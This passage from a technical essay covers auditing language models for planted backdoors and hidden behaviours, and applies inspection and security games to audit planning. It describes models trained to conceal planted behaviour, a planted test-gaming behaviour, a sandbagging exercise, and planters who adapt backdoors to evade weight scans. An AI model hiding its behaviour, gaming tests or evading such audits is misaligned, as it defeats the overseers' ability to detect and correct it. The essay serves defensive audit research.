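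Team 4 identified less than 15 per cent of the planted behaviours and never found their cause. Queries could have revealed it, because the model would describe the invented Oxford study, with all 52 faults, to anyone who asked about it. But Team 4 had no reason to ask, so in the game's terms it never searched where the hit rate was high. Query access was also not enough to identify the underperforming models in the sandbagging exercise.

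Three of the four teams succeeded, but that doesn't establish a detection rate of 75 per cent. The organisers created Teams 1 and 2 by splitting one team after a member had solved the problem in 90 minutes. The instructions mentioned potentially concerning behaviours, so the teams knew there was something to find. The exercise used only one model, with no clean model for comparison, so it couldn't measure false alarms. The planted objective also depended on documents that stated it outright, which a real planter would have no reason to supply.

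The auditor of an open-weight model usually has the weights but not the training data. Three of the four teams had more access than that and one had less, so the exercise doesn't show how well such an auditor would do.

### An automated auditor and 56 models

Human teams are expensive, and they can't repeat a blind test once they know the answer. *AuditBench* instead uses an AI agent as the auditor, so the same audit can be run many times. The agent audits 56 models, made by planting each of 14 behaviours in four ways. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in almost every conversation. Others are narrower, such as favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy.

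The researchers planted each behaviour using either example conversations that displayed it or documents that described it. They then trained the models not to disclose the behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger method. Before this training, models trained on the conversations disclosed their behaviour on about 9 per cent of test prompts, and those trained on the documents did so on about 51 per cent. After the stronger method, the rates fell to about 1 and 2 per cent. Asking a model what it is hiding is therefore an easy test that may catch a careless planter, but it is nearly useless against one who has trained the model not to disclose the behaviour.

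The auditing agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could chat with the target model and, in most versions of the test, use one other tool. After a limited investigation, it made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and the audit succeeded if any guess was right. The agent audited each model 16 times with each set of tools.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
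|---|---|
| Many varied texts for the target to continue, written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| The target's own versions of what a user might say, with the same kind of help | 53.2% |
| Openings for the target's answers, with the same kind of help | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Any of the three tools above, without the helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Results from Petri, a program that runs many test conversations | 30.9% |
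| A way of adjusting the target's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

Giving the agent more tools did not always help it find more planted behaviours. Adjusting models towards honesty often made them admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted effort on these. Tools for looking inside the model raised the success rate on the easiest models but lowered it on those with the stronger concealment training.

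The method of planting mattered about as much as the choice of tool. Across the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3 per cent of the time when the behaviour was planted with documents and the model was given the weaker concealment training, but only 22.2 per cent of the time when the behaviour was planted with conversations and the concealment training was stronger. The best tool reached 86.6 per cent on the easier group. On the harder group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve did worse than chat.

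In the behaviour most like a backdoor, the model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. An agent with ordinary chat rarely found it because, as with Team 4, the difficulty was knowing where to look. When the agent could have the target model write the user's side of a conversation, the model produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then tried that claim and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of one version of the model and 14 of 16 of another.

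The hit rate depends on the auditor's skill as well as on the tools, since agents also failed when they had the evidence. One planted behaviour was to write programs that passed a set of tests by storing the expected answers. A sparse autoencoder showed the agent features related to programming competitions, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour. Agents never used the text-continuation tool in two thirds of the audits that offered it without a helper.

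A stronger agent with more time would probably do better. But the figures may also be too high, because the agent could make nine wrong guesses without penalty and, as *AuditBench* notes, behaviours trained this narrowly may leave clearer traces than those that arise in other ways. Every model contained exactly one planted behaviour, so the test does not measure how often an agent would report one in a clean model.

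### Choosing between a tampered model and its twin

A paired test avoids that last problem by including a clean model. In *Who's the Evil Twin?* (Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues, 2025), one team trained two similar models, one clean and one with an undesired behaviour, and another team tried to pick out the tampered one. Guessing is right half the time, so if a method identifies the tampered model with probability k and otherwise guesses, its accuracy a is k + (1 − k)/2, which gives k = 2a − 1. A method with 82 per cent accuracy, for example, would be identifying the tampered model 64 per cent of the time and guessing the other 36 per cent.

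In one round, the models sorted small photographs into ten classes, and the tampered ones labelled any image with a red triangle in the corner as a truck. The auditors tried five methods:

| Method | Accuracy | k, from the formula above |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for small changes to the input that shift the model's output most | 43% | None (worse than guessing) |
| Adding random noise to the images | 58% | 16% |
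| Comparing the two models' internal features | 60% | 20% |
| Measuring which pixels influence the answer | 73% | 46% |
| Changing each image slightly in the direction that most increases the model's error | 82% | 64% |

The samples were small. The 73 per cent, for instance, is 11 correct answers out of 15. When the auditors learned that trucks were overrepresented in the tampered training data, the best method's score rose to 100 per cent, but it still did not reveal the red triangle. Knowing only that the model is bad would be enough for an auditor following the reject rule, but not for one who wants to remove the backdoor and check that it has gone.

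Few of these methods carried over to language models. In one round, the auditors needed no hints to extract hidden instructions that told the model to use a user's private data. In the other rounds, they mostly needed hints. They had to be told to ask for stories about cancer patients before they noticed that one model gave these stories happier endings, and they never worked out that it had been trained on false medical claims. After hints about the context, they discovered that another model promoted a detergent brand. They needed what Balappanawar and colleagues call a strong hint to find that a third had lost its knowledge of the Harry Potter books. Each of these rounds involved a single pair of models, so the results show that such audits can be difficult but not how often they succeed.

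Real auditors rarely receive a clean version of the suspect model for comparison. If the suspect is an altered copy of a published model, they can compare it with the original, but changes made for legitimate reasons also produce differences. In the medical round, extra components in one model immediately revealed that it had the planted behaviour, because the team that trained the pair had altered only that one. Such components would be very weak evidence on a public website where thousands of people add them legitimately.

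### Scanning open-weight models

A scanner that doesn't need a twin, a hint or the training data would suit open-weight models better. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Microsoft developed. It works because language models tend to memorise the examples used to plant a backdoor. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue in 510 different ways. It then looks for strings that recur in the output and tests each as a possible trigger.

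Three signs suggest that a string is a trigger. The model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and the output differs from what the same prompt would normally produce. The scanner keeps the ten strings that show these signs most strongly and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

Of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat a fixed hostile sentence, the scanner found 36 (88 per cent), and it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also found five of six backdoors that made a model write insecure code. Detection rates varied by model family, from 12 out of 12 for one to four out of six for another. When it missed a backdoor, the trigger either did not stand out among the recurring strings or did not rank among the top ten.

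These are the best figures for any realistic audit of open-weight models described here, but they cover a narrow range of backdoors. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained 39 of the 41 models themselves, all with the same trigger and fixed output. The 88 per cent shows how reliably the scanner finds one backdoor in different models, and is weaker evidence of how well it finds different backdoors. The false-alarm figure is also uncertain, since a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5 per cent chance of passing all 13.

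The scanner is designed for backdoors that have a fixed trigger and were trained in with example answers. It can search for triggers without a description of the harmful behaviour, but its last step needs a way to recognise harm. For the hostile sentence, the researchers measured how similar the answers to different questions became, and for insecure code they used a program that detects security flaws. An auditor worried about biased medical advice would need another measure. Microsoft says in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) that the scanner works best when the backdoor's output is fixed, may miss triggers planted to identify a model's owner, and should be only one of several defences.

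*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) later tested the scanner's premise on a backdoor activated by an obsessive interest in Harry Potter rather than by a fixed phrase. The tampered model produced 512 texts without any prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The test used a simpler procedure than the full scanner, but a scanner that relies on the model repeating its training examples has little evidence to use if those examples rarely appear.

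A planter who knows how a scan works can also train against it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) presents a scan that reads a model's weights without running the model. The scan recovered part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, but in none of the 16 whose planter had adapted to it. Adapting did not have to make the backdoor less effective. The weights still held traces of the trigger, so a better scan might find it, but the planter could adapt to that scan too. A hit rate measured against planters who did not know about the test is therefore an upper limit on what the auditor can expect once the test is public.

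### Backdoors that no efficient search can find

Cryptography suggests that there are backdoors no practical test would detect. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model to decide on loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it alter any application very slightly so that the model approves it. The paper proves two separate results about whether the bank could detect the backdoor.

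One proof shows that any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) can be given a backdoor that an auditor limited to sending queries has no practical way to detect. The auditor cannot feasibly find an input on which the tampered model and the original give different answers, because the trigger works like a digital signature, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Like most of modern cryptography, the proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Against such a backdoor, h is effectively zero everywhere, and no practical number of queries will raise p to the deterrence threshold.

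An auditor who has the weights still can't produce the trigger, but could notice that the model contains a signature check, which Goldwasser and colleagues make no attempt to hide. The proof therefore rules out finding the backdoor by testing inputs, but an auditor might still reject the model after examining its structure.

Their other result covers auditors who have the weights and the training data. The planter follows the agreed training method and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. No efficient procedure can then distinguish the tampered model from a clean one, assuming certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. The proof applies only to a simple kind of network built on random features. A similar proof, under a different assumption, covers another simple kind with one hidden layer. Neither proof shows that anyone can hide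 a backdoor this well in a large language model.

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted source must assume the risk of a backdoor. This is true if the source could have used one of their methods for planting undetectable backdoors. But the backdoors that people actually plant may still be detectable, and Microsoft's scanner found most of the ones it was tested on.

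The bank also has defences that don't require finding a backdoor. It could supply the random numbers itself and demand proof that the company used them, although this works only if the training method is fixed in advance. It could also add random noise to each application before the model sees it. This disables any trigger that depends on a small enough change, but a planter who knows how much noise to expect can use a larger one. Further training is less promising, since Goldwasser and colleagues show that the signature kind of backdoor can survive it. They leave open whether the other kind can.

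### Judging one input at a time

Instead of searching a model for its trigger, a defender can wait until somebody uses the model and judge each input as it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues study this in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (2025), precisely because undetectable backdoors exist when the defender has to judge the model as a whole. Their game has four steps:

1. The attacker chooses a function and the distribution from which ordinary inputs come. The function stands for the clean model and answers 0 or 1 to every input.
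2. Chance draws a trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a tampered function that gives a different answer on the trigger but differs from the original on at most a small share ε of ordinary inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with an ordinary input or the tampered function with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

A defender with unlimited computing power can exploit the trigger's rarity. To check an input, the defender samples the suspect function's answers, uses them to predict what the function should answer for that input, and repeats this with fresh samples. If most predictions disagree with the actual answer, the defender rejects the input. The samples seldom include anything the attacker changed, so the predictions usually match the original function.

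How well this works depends on the VC dimension of the family of functions the attacker can choose from. This is the largest number of inputs to which the family can give every possible combination of answers, and it measures how flexible the family is. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's best guaranteed chance of being right is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC × ε)),

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". If the VC dimension is 1,000 and the tampered function differs on one input in a million, the product is 0.001 and the defender is nearly always right. If it differs on one input in 1,000, the product is 1 and the guarantee may be no better than a coin toss. Large language models are so flexible that the formula promises little for them unless the backdoor is extraordinarily rare.

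Real defenders also have limited computing power. Any family of functions that a computer can learn efficiently from examples can also be defended efficiently. For decision trees, which answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, defence is even easier than learning when ordinary inputs are uniformly random, because the defender only has to reject inputs that lead to an unusually long series of questions. But for circuits of moderate size, a family that covers most practical computations, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing. This result assumes that one-way functions exist and that programs can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs a scrambled one came from.

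The positive results depend on the attacker not choosing the trigger. If the attacker could choose it, the original and tampered functions could be symmetric, and the defender could not tell them apart. Real attackers choose the trigger, so the theorems do not guarantee that run-time checks will work against them. The negative result also does not show that these checks will fail on models produced by ordinary training, because the attacker in that proof writes the function directly.

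*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers a planter who can influence the model only through the labels on its training examples, which mark some inputs as triggers and others as ordinary. If training on those examples teaches the model the rule for recognising triggers, an auditor with the same number of labelled examples can run the same training and learn the same rule. The planter therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for such an auditor to learn.

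Experiments on four language models supported this. When the secret rule was simple, the planter's models applied it correctly to 86–94 per cent of new inputs, and the auditor's reconstruction was right 85–93 per cent of the time. When the rule was cryptographically hard, both figures stayed at about 50 per cent, which is chance, so the backdoor did not work.

Kaneko stresses that reconstructing a rule is different from detecting that a backdoor exists. To reconstruct the rule, the auditor needs examples of triggered inputs, and there may be none before the first incident. The result is most useful after an incident, when investigators have logs of the misbehaviour and want to block every variant of the trigger. It also does not cover planters who write a backdoor directly into the weights, which anyone who alters and redistributes an open-weight model could attempt.

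### Which assumptions of the game fail

The basic game assumes that the auditor can list all N places. Nuclear inspectors can count casks, but nobody can list every trigger a language model might respond to. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words) allows about a billion ordered pairs and 33 trillion triples, and many models have larger vocabularies. Triggers can also be styles or topics. The auditor therefore has to group triggers into broad classes and test a few from each. Broader classes make the list shorter but lower the hit rate, because each test covers less of its class.

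Imprecise triggers make backdoors easier to find. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor. In one small model, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. They warn that a planter could train the model to respond only to the exact trigger.

Some places will be missing from any list. If the planter uses an unlisted place with probability u, the detection probability for one planted behaviour becomes

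p = (1 − u) × (n/N) × h.

With u = 0.4 and a hit rate of one half, an auditor who examines every listed place has a 30 per cent chance of detecting the behaviour instead of 50. If the planter has seen the list and avoids it, u is 1 and the detection probability p is zero. The auditor cannot estimate u by testing the listed places more thoroughly, so part of the budget should go to open-ended methods, such as having the model write the user's side of a conversation, which can reveal places the auditor had not thought of.

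The hit rate also varies with the behaviour and how it was trained in. The planter chooses both, so the auditor should plan for the lowest rate the planter can achieve, not the average. *AuditBench* reports that the agent found the behaviour 51.3 per cent of the time in the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent of the time in the hardest. Deterring planting takes a loss of 0.95 times the planter's gain for the easiest group and 3.5 times the gain for the hardest.

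Finally, repeated audits may miss a behaviour for the same reason. With ordinary chat, the agent found a model's strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits, but a tendency to defer to mistaken users in only 17 of 64, an average of 60 per cent. If that rate applied to both behaviours, two independent audits would find 84 per cent of them. At the actual rates, two audits would find only 73 per cent, because the second mostly finds the behaviour that the first would have found anyway.

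A second audit with a different tool does better. With the results from Petri, the agent found the concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 audits but the deference in 41. One audit with each tool would find 85 per cent of the behaviours on average, assuming that the two fail independently. These two behaviours show an unusually large contrast, so the gain will often be smaller. Still, comparing tools by their average success can mislead. Petri's average over all 14 behaviours was below that of ordinary chat, but Petri was the better choice for a second audit here.

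Different methods can also share a weakness. The three successful teams in the blind audit used different methods, but all depended on the same documents in the training data. If those documents had been missing, all three might have failed.

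## Choosing at random where and when to audit

An auditor who regards all places as alike can choose among them with equal probability. The probabilities need to differ when a backdoor is worth more to its planter in some places than in others, as it may be in banking software compared with recipe advice. They also need to differ when the auditor's tests work better in some places, which may be the case. If a supplier keeps releasing new versions of a model, the auditor also has to choose which versions to examine.

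### Making places equally attractive

Suppose a planter can hide a behaviour in one of two places in a model, the first worth 3 to the planter and the second worth 1, and the auditor can examine only one of them. The auditor always finds a behaviour hidden in the place examined, and a planter who is caught gains 0. If the auditor always examines the first place, the planter uses the second and gains 1. Tossing a fair coin is worse for the auditor, because the planter then uses the first place and gains 3 half of the time, or 1.5 on average.

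If the auditor examines the first place with probability q, the planter gains 3(1 − q) on average by planting there and q by planting in the second place. Raising q lowers the first gain and raises the second. The planter will choose the place with the higher gain, so the auditor does best by making the two gains equal, which happens at q = 3/4. The planter then gains 0.75 on average from either place, compared with 1 if the auditor always examined the first.

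If neither side knows the other's odds, the planter also randomises, and in equilibrium uses the valuable place only one time in four. Checks there then find something 25 per cent of the time, and checks of the second place 75 per cent. An auditor that used these rates to decide where to check would move its checks to the second place, and planters would return to the valuable one. A low rate of finds in a valuable place may therefore mean that the checks are deterring planters.

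With more places, the auditor picks a level c for the planter's average gain and examines a place worth v with probability 1 − c/v. It sets c so that these probabilities add up to the number of audits it can run. A place worth less than c gets no audit, because the planter gains more on average elsewhere. Suppose the model has a third place worth 0.5. With one audit, c is still 0.75, and the auditor can ignore the third place. With two audits, c falls to 0.3, and the auditor examines the three places with probabilities of 90, 70 and 40 per cent.

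When tests are weak, the auditor should focus more on the valuable places. With a hit rate of h, the auditor has to examine a place 1/h times as often for the same effect, so the probability of examining it becomes (1 − c/v)/h. If the hit rate is one half in the two-place example, examining the first place every time still leaves the planter an average gain of 1.5 there, more than the 1 available in the second, so the auditor should always examine the first. Randomising helps in this example only if the hit rate is above two thirds.

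### Several hidden items and several audits

In *Hide-and-Seek Game with Capacitated Locations and Imperfect Detection*, Bahamondes and Dahan (2023) solve a larger version of this problem. A hider distributes several items among locations, and a seeker inspects a limited number of them. Each location has a limited capacity and its own detection rate, which corresponds to the hit rate. The seeker tries to minimise the number of undetected items, while the hider tries to maximise it.

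With one hidden item and one inspection, the seeker inspects each location with a probability inversely proportional to its detection rate. If the detection rates at two locations are 100 and 50 per cent, the seeker inspects the second two times in three, and the item has a one-third chance of being detected in either. If auditors concentrated on the places where their tests work best, the planter could easily choose a location where detection was less likely.

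The solution becomes less even when there are more items. In one of Bahamondes and Dahan's examples, the hider has seven items and the seeker can inspect three of six locations. The last column follows from their figures:

| Location | Detection rate | Chance of inspection | Average number of items hidden | Average finds per inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 0% | 2.00 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 25% | 100% | 2.00 | 0.50 |
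| 3 | 33% | 93% | 1.40 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 100% | 31% | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 80% | 39% | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| 6 | 83% | 37% | 0.56 | 0.47 |

The seeker never inspects the first location, although the hider fills it with two items, because an inspection there would find only 0.25 items on average, about half as many as anywhere else. The seeker inspects the second location every time, but items there escape 75 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent in the last four locations. On average, 5.57 of the seven items escape.

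The seeker can safely ignore the first location only because it holds at most two items. Nothing obvious limits how many behaviours a planter can put in one part of a language model. Without a limit, the hider would move more items into the uninspected location until the seeker had to inspect it too.

Bahamondes and Dahan count the items that go undetected, which suits an auditor who removes whatever it finds. For this count, only each location's chance of inspection matters, not which locations the seeker inspects together. They show that the seeker can always achieve the right chances by drawing at random from a list of schedules, with at most one more schedule than there are locations.

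Choosing from a short list of audit schedules can be dangerous for an auditor who rejects a model after a single find. Suppose there are four places and two audits, and the auditor tosses a coin to decide whether to audit places 1 and 2 or places 3 and 4. Each place has a 50 per cent chance of an audit, but a planter who knows the schedules and puts one behaviour in place 1 and another in place 2 escapes half of the time. If the auditor instead picks from all six possible pairs with equal probability, that planter escapes only if the pair is places 3 and 4, or one time in six. This auditor should therefore randomise which places are audited together, as well as whether each place is audited.

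### Tools that differ, and whether to conceal them

An auditor may have a strong test that it can run only a few times and several weaker ones. McCann and Dahan, in *Inspection Games with Incomplete Information and Heterogeneous Resources*, study an inspector whose tools have different detection rates and a smuggler whose items do different amounts of damage. Neither side knows exactly what the other has. The inspector wants to find as much damage as possible and can use at most one tool at each location.

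Their method sorts the locations into zones. In one example, five locations can hold 5, 4, 4, 2 and 1 items, and the inspector has four tools, which detect items 90, 80, 80 and 55 per cent of the time. The smuggler has 16 items worth 108 in total. The inspector rotates the three best tools through the three largest locations, so items in each have an 83 per cent chance of being detected. The smuggler hides goods worth 24.7 on average in each. The weakest tool always goes to the fourth location, which holds goods worth 22. The fifth location is never inspected, although it holds one of the two most valuable items, worth 12. The weakest tool would find goods worth only 6.6 on average there, compared with 12.1 at the fourth location.

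In the equilibrium that McCann and Dahan construct, the smuggler's hiding strategy depends on the capacities of the locations and the values of the items, but not on the inspector's tools. The inspector therefore gains nothing by concealing how good its tools are, although better tools do reduce how much gets through.

Information about the smuggler is valuable, however. McCann and Dahan applied the game to drug inspections at American ports, using records of seizures and cargo traffic. In their model, inspectors who knew which of six typical cargoes a cartel would send detected $20.04 million more in drugs a year in California, and $7.38 million more in Florida, than inspectors who were completely uncertain. These figures rest on several rough assumptions, including that the authorities intercept a tenth of smuggled drugs. The best choice of tools also depended on how concentrated the traffic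 was. When inspectors knew little about the cargo, a few accurate tools worked best in California, where two ports handle 75.8 per cent of the traffic, and a larger number of cheaper tools worked best in Florida, where the top two handle 40.9 per cent.

The result about concealment requires each tool to work equally well on every item and in every location. Tests for hidden behaviours don't meet this condition. Suppose an auditor can examine one of two equally valuable places, and its test always works in one but only half the time in the other. If the planter knows which is which, the auditor has to examine the weak place two times in three, and detects one behaviour in three, as in the earlier example. If the planter has no idea which place is weak, the auditor can always examine the strong one, so secrecy raises the detection probability from a third to a half.

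McCann and Dahan also treat the detection rates as fixed. A planter who can train a model to pass a known test lowers the auditor's hit rate, but a smuggler in their game can't lower the inspector's. Their smuggler always hides everything, so an inspector can't deter smuggling by showing how strong its inspections are. They suggest letting detection depend on both the tool and the item, and allowing several tools to inspect the same location. Both extensions would bring the game closer to AI auditing.

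### Choosing the penalty as well as the places

Some auditors can also decide how severely to punish what they find. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) uses the example of a hospital that checks whether employees have looked at patients' records without permission. The hospital announces a fine for violations and the probability that it will audit each record. A higher fine deters more violations, but it also does the hospital more harm, even if nobody breaks the rules, because employees who fear punishment work less well.

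A penalty changes the odds in the two-place example. Suppose an undetected behaviour harms the auditor as much as it benefits the planter, and setting each unit of penalty lowers the auditor's payoff by 0.3, perhaps because honest suppliers charge more to accept a harsh contract. The planter can also plant nothing, which Blocki and colleagues represent as a dummy target with zero value.

| Penalty | Chance of examining the first place | Planter's average gain from planting | Auditor's loss from planting | Cost of the penalty | Auditor's total loss |
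|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 67% | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.3 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 62.5% | −0.125 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.60 |

With a penalty of 1, the planter still gains from planting, and the auditor can at best steer it to the less harmful place by examining the more harmful one slightly more often. The penalty then lowers the auditor's payoff without deterring the planter. With a penalty of 2, the planter doesn't plant anything. The moderate penalty is therefore worse for the auditor than either no penalty or a heavy one. Blocki and colleagues warn that the defender's payoff may have more than one peak as the penalty rises, so an auditor shouldn't simply raise the penalty until the results stop improving.

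They also find that the auditor should skip targets where the attacker would gain less, even without an audit, than it expects from its best alternative. This is the same rule as for places worth less than c.

The hospital in this game can audit only one target. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2014) adds several auditors, each able to examine only certain targets, such as a manager who can check only their own staff. If only one medical specialist can examine four medical places, the audit probabilities of those places can't add up to more than 1, however many programmers there are. An equalised plan may then be impossible, and hiring another specialist would help more than hiring another programmer. The paper also provides a method for setting a different penalty for each target.

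A company that buys a model can write damages into the contract, and a website that hosts open-weight models can close an uploader's account. But in the hospital game, outsiders eventually discover the violations that audits miss, whereas the victims of a backdoor may never learn of it. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026), a more recent study of audit policies, still lists noisy or partial verification and richer penalties as open problems.

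### Assigning evaluators to AI models

*Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) proposes using this kind of game to assign the people and programs that evaluate AI models. The proposal starts from Stackelberg security games, in which the leader defends several targets with limited protection. Los Angeles International Airport, the US Federal Air Marshals Service and the US Coast Guard have used such games to plan patrols.

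In the proposal, the targets are domains such as coding, medicine and law, and the auditor assigns human experts and weaker language models to them. Coding errors may be more common but medical errors may be more harmful, so an hour of reviewing prevents different amounts of harm in each domain. The game determines how much effort each domain gets. Within each domain, the reviewers use their usual methods, such as trying to provoke harmful answers.

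Kim and colleagues don't solve a specific model or test the idea on an AI system. They acknowledge that the payoffs would have to reflect rare disasters as well as average errors, and that nobody has a unified way to model the different mistakes people and programs make. Many tasks also combine several domains.

Misjudging the payoffs can greatly increase the planter's gain. In the example with three places worth 3, 1 and 0.5, an auditor with one audit ignores the third. If that place is really worth 2, the planter uses it and gains 2 instead of 0.75. An auditor who plans for a value of 2 examines the first place 60 per cent of the time and the third 40 per cent. The planter then gains at most 1.2, whether the third place is worth 2 or 0.5. Compared with ignoring the third place, this plan raises the planter's gain by 0.45 if that place is worth 0.5 and lowers it by 0.8 if it is worth 2.

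Kim and colleagues would also use these games to audit training data, including the human judgements used to train models to give better answers. They cite research in which corrupting 1 to 5 per cent of such judgements changed a model's behaviour. If 1 per cent are corrupt, a random sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one, although the auditor still has to recognise it. Random sampling is much less useful for the large text collections that models learn from first, where about 250 corrupt documents may be enough to change a model's behaviour, regardless of the collection's size. If the collection has 10 million documents, a random sample of 300 has less than a 1 per cent chance of including a corrupt one, so the auditor would need some way to identify the more suspicious documents.

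### Choosing when to audit

Suppose a supplier releases three versions of a model each year, and the auditor can examine only one. After each release, the supplier learns whether an audit took place. The two-night smuggling game has the same structure, and von Stengel solves it for any number of rounds and inspections.

Let t be the number of rounds left, j the number of inspections left, and b the penalty factor, meaning the loss from a detected violation divided by the gain from a successful one. As long as there are fewer inspections than rounds, the inspector inspects in the next round with probability

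W(t − 1, j − 1) / W(t, j),

where

W(t, j) = b^j + t × b^(j − 1) + (t choose 2) × b^(j − 2) + … + (t choose j).

"t choose 2" is the number of ways to pick 2 rounds out of t. If the inspector has enough inspections for all remaining rounds, it inspects in every one.

With one inspection left, W(t, 1) is b + t and W(t − 1, 0) is 1, so the probability of inspecting in the current round is 1/(t + b). For three rounds and a penalty factor of 1, the inspector inspects in the first round with probability 1/4. If it has not inspected by the second round, it does so then with probability 1/3, and otherwise it always inspects in the third. Overall, the inspection falls in the first round 25 per cent of the time, in the second 25 per cent and in the third 50 per cent. The last round is more likely because an early inspection leaves the inspectee free to violate afterwards.

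These odds make a single violation equally attractive in the first round or later. An inspectee who violates in the first round gains 1 three times in four and loses 1 otherwise, for an average of 0.5. If the inspectee waits, there is a one in four chance that the inspection is used in the first round, and the inspectee can then safely gain 1. Otherwise, the inspectee faces the two-round game, which is worth 1/3. The average from waiting is therefore also 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 0.5.

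Von Stengel's main result is that the inspector's odds of inspecting don't depend on how many violations the inspectee plans. This matters because the inspector does not learn what happened in rounds without an inspection. The inspectee's gain does depend on the number, rising from 0.5 with one planned violation to 0.75 with two. An inspectee who violates in the first round has a 1/4 chance of losing 1, and otherwise gains 1 and continues to a game worth 1/3, which gives 3/4 × (1 + 1/3) − 1/4 = 0.75.

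The second violation adds only 0.25 because the game ends at the first detection. That rule fits a named supplier whom every customer drops after one confirmed backdoor. An anonymous uploader who can return under a new name would do better by violating in every round. With one inspection in three rounds, the uploader would succeed twice and fail once, for a total gain of 1, whatever odds the inspector chose.

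The independence result also requires the penalty for each violation to be proportional to its reward. If a supplier loses the same contract whether the auditor finds a minor backdoor or a very valuable one, the best odds can change with the number of violations still planned, which the auditor doesn't know.

When the penalty factor is zero, the formula reduces to j/t, and every set of rounds is equally likely to be inspected. A heavier penalty lets the inspector save its inspection for later. With a factor of 4, the chances of inspection in the three-round game become 1/7, 1/6 and then 1, and a single violation is worth only 2/7, or about 0.29.

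In von Stengel's game, an inspection always detects a violation, but only in the round in which it occurs. Audits of AI models miss some backdoors, so the game is too favourable to the auditor in that respect. But a backdoor in the first version of a model may still be present in the third, so a later audit can find it. An auditor worried mainly about lasting backdoors therefore has another reason to save more of its audits for later, although customers remain exposed in the meantime.

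The auditor can also weaken the supplier's position by not revealing which versions it has examined until the year is over. The supplier then can't wait until the inspection has happened before planting a backdoor, so the auditor can give each version a one-third chance of being examined. With a penalty factor of 1, a single violation is worth 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 to the supplier instead of 1/2. This works only if, when the auditor finds a backdoor, it can keep customers from using that version without alerting the supplier.

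### What to publish and what to keep secret

Committing to an audit rate deters planting only if planters know the rate and believe the auditor will keep to it. They don't need to know which places the auditor will draw. The auditor can make the draw after the planter has released the model, so nobody can leak it beforehand.

Publishing the odds need not make them less effective. Because Bahamondes and Dahan's game is zero-sum, neither player benefits from seeing the other's odds before choosing. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) extends part of this result to non-zero-sum security games in which any resource that can protect a set of targets can also protect any part of that set. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017) calls this condition minor. In these games, the defender's best announced odds are also best when both sides choose simultaneously, although the attacker may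 respond differently. An auditor can therefore use the same odds without knowing whether planters have read its plan.

Planters also need a reason to believe the announcement. An auditor's record can supply one, but *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) explains that the usual argument for this in security games relies on a defender who chooses a course of action every day. Airport patrols are visible and frequent enough for this, but audits of AI models are less frequent, and outsiders rarely see them. An auditor could publish its past draws after a delay, or have an independent party run and record each draw, so planters could check that it examines as many places as it promised.

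Blocki and colleagues go further and reject "security through obscurity". They argue that audit methods, like cryptographic algorithms, should remain secure even when everyone knows how they work. But users of a public algorithm still keep their keys secret. Auditors similarly need to keep the random draw secret, and they may have to keep the tests secret too. The scan of model weights described earlier failed on every backdoor whose planter had adapted to it, so publishing such a test in full could reduce its hit rate to almost nothing.

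Relying on complete secrecy isn't safe either. Kim and colleagues note that attackers can often learn part of an audit policy, such as which samples auditors tend to recheck. They recommend planning for an attacker who observes the policy, because a plan that works against such an attacker should also work against one who knows less. An auditor should therefore assume that planters know its odds of auditing and its published tests, and count only on the hit rate of tests that planters have not been able to train against.

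Suppose an auditor examines 60 of 100 places with both a published test and a reserve test. The published test finds half of ordinary backdoors but none designed to evade it. The reserve test finds 40 per cent of the backdoors designed to evade the published test. The planter of such a backdoor faces a 60/100 × 0.4 = 24 per cent chance of detection, which is enough to deter someone who would lose four times as much if caught as they would gain if not. Without the reserve test, the chance would be zero. The auditor can announce that it examines 60 places and publish the reserve test's success rate in blind exercises without revealing how the test works. However, planters get a clue about the reserve test from each rejected model, so the auditor will have to replace the test from time to time.

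## Several planted behaviours: rejecting or repairing the model

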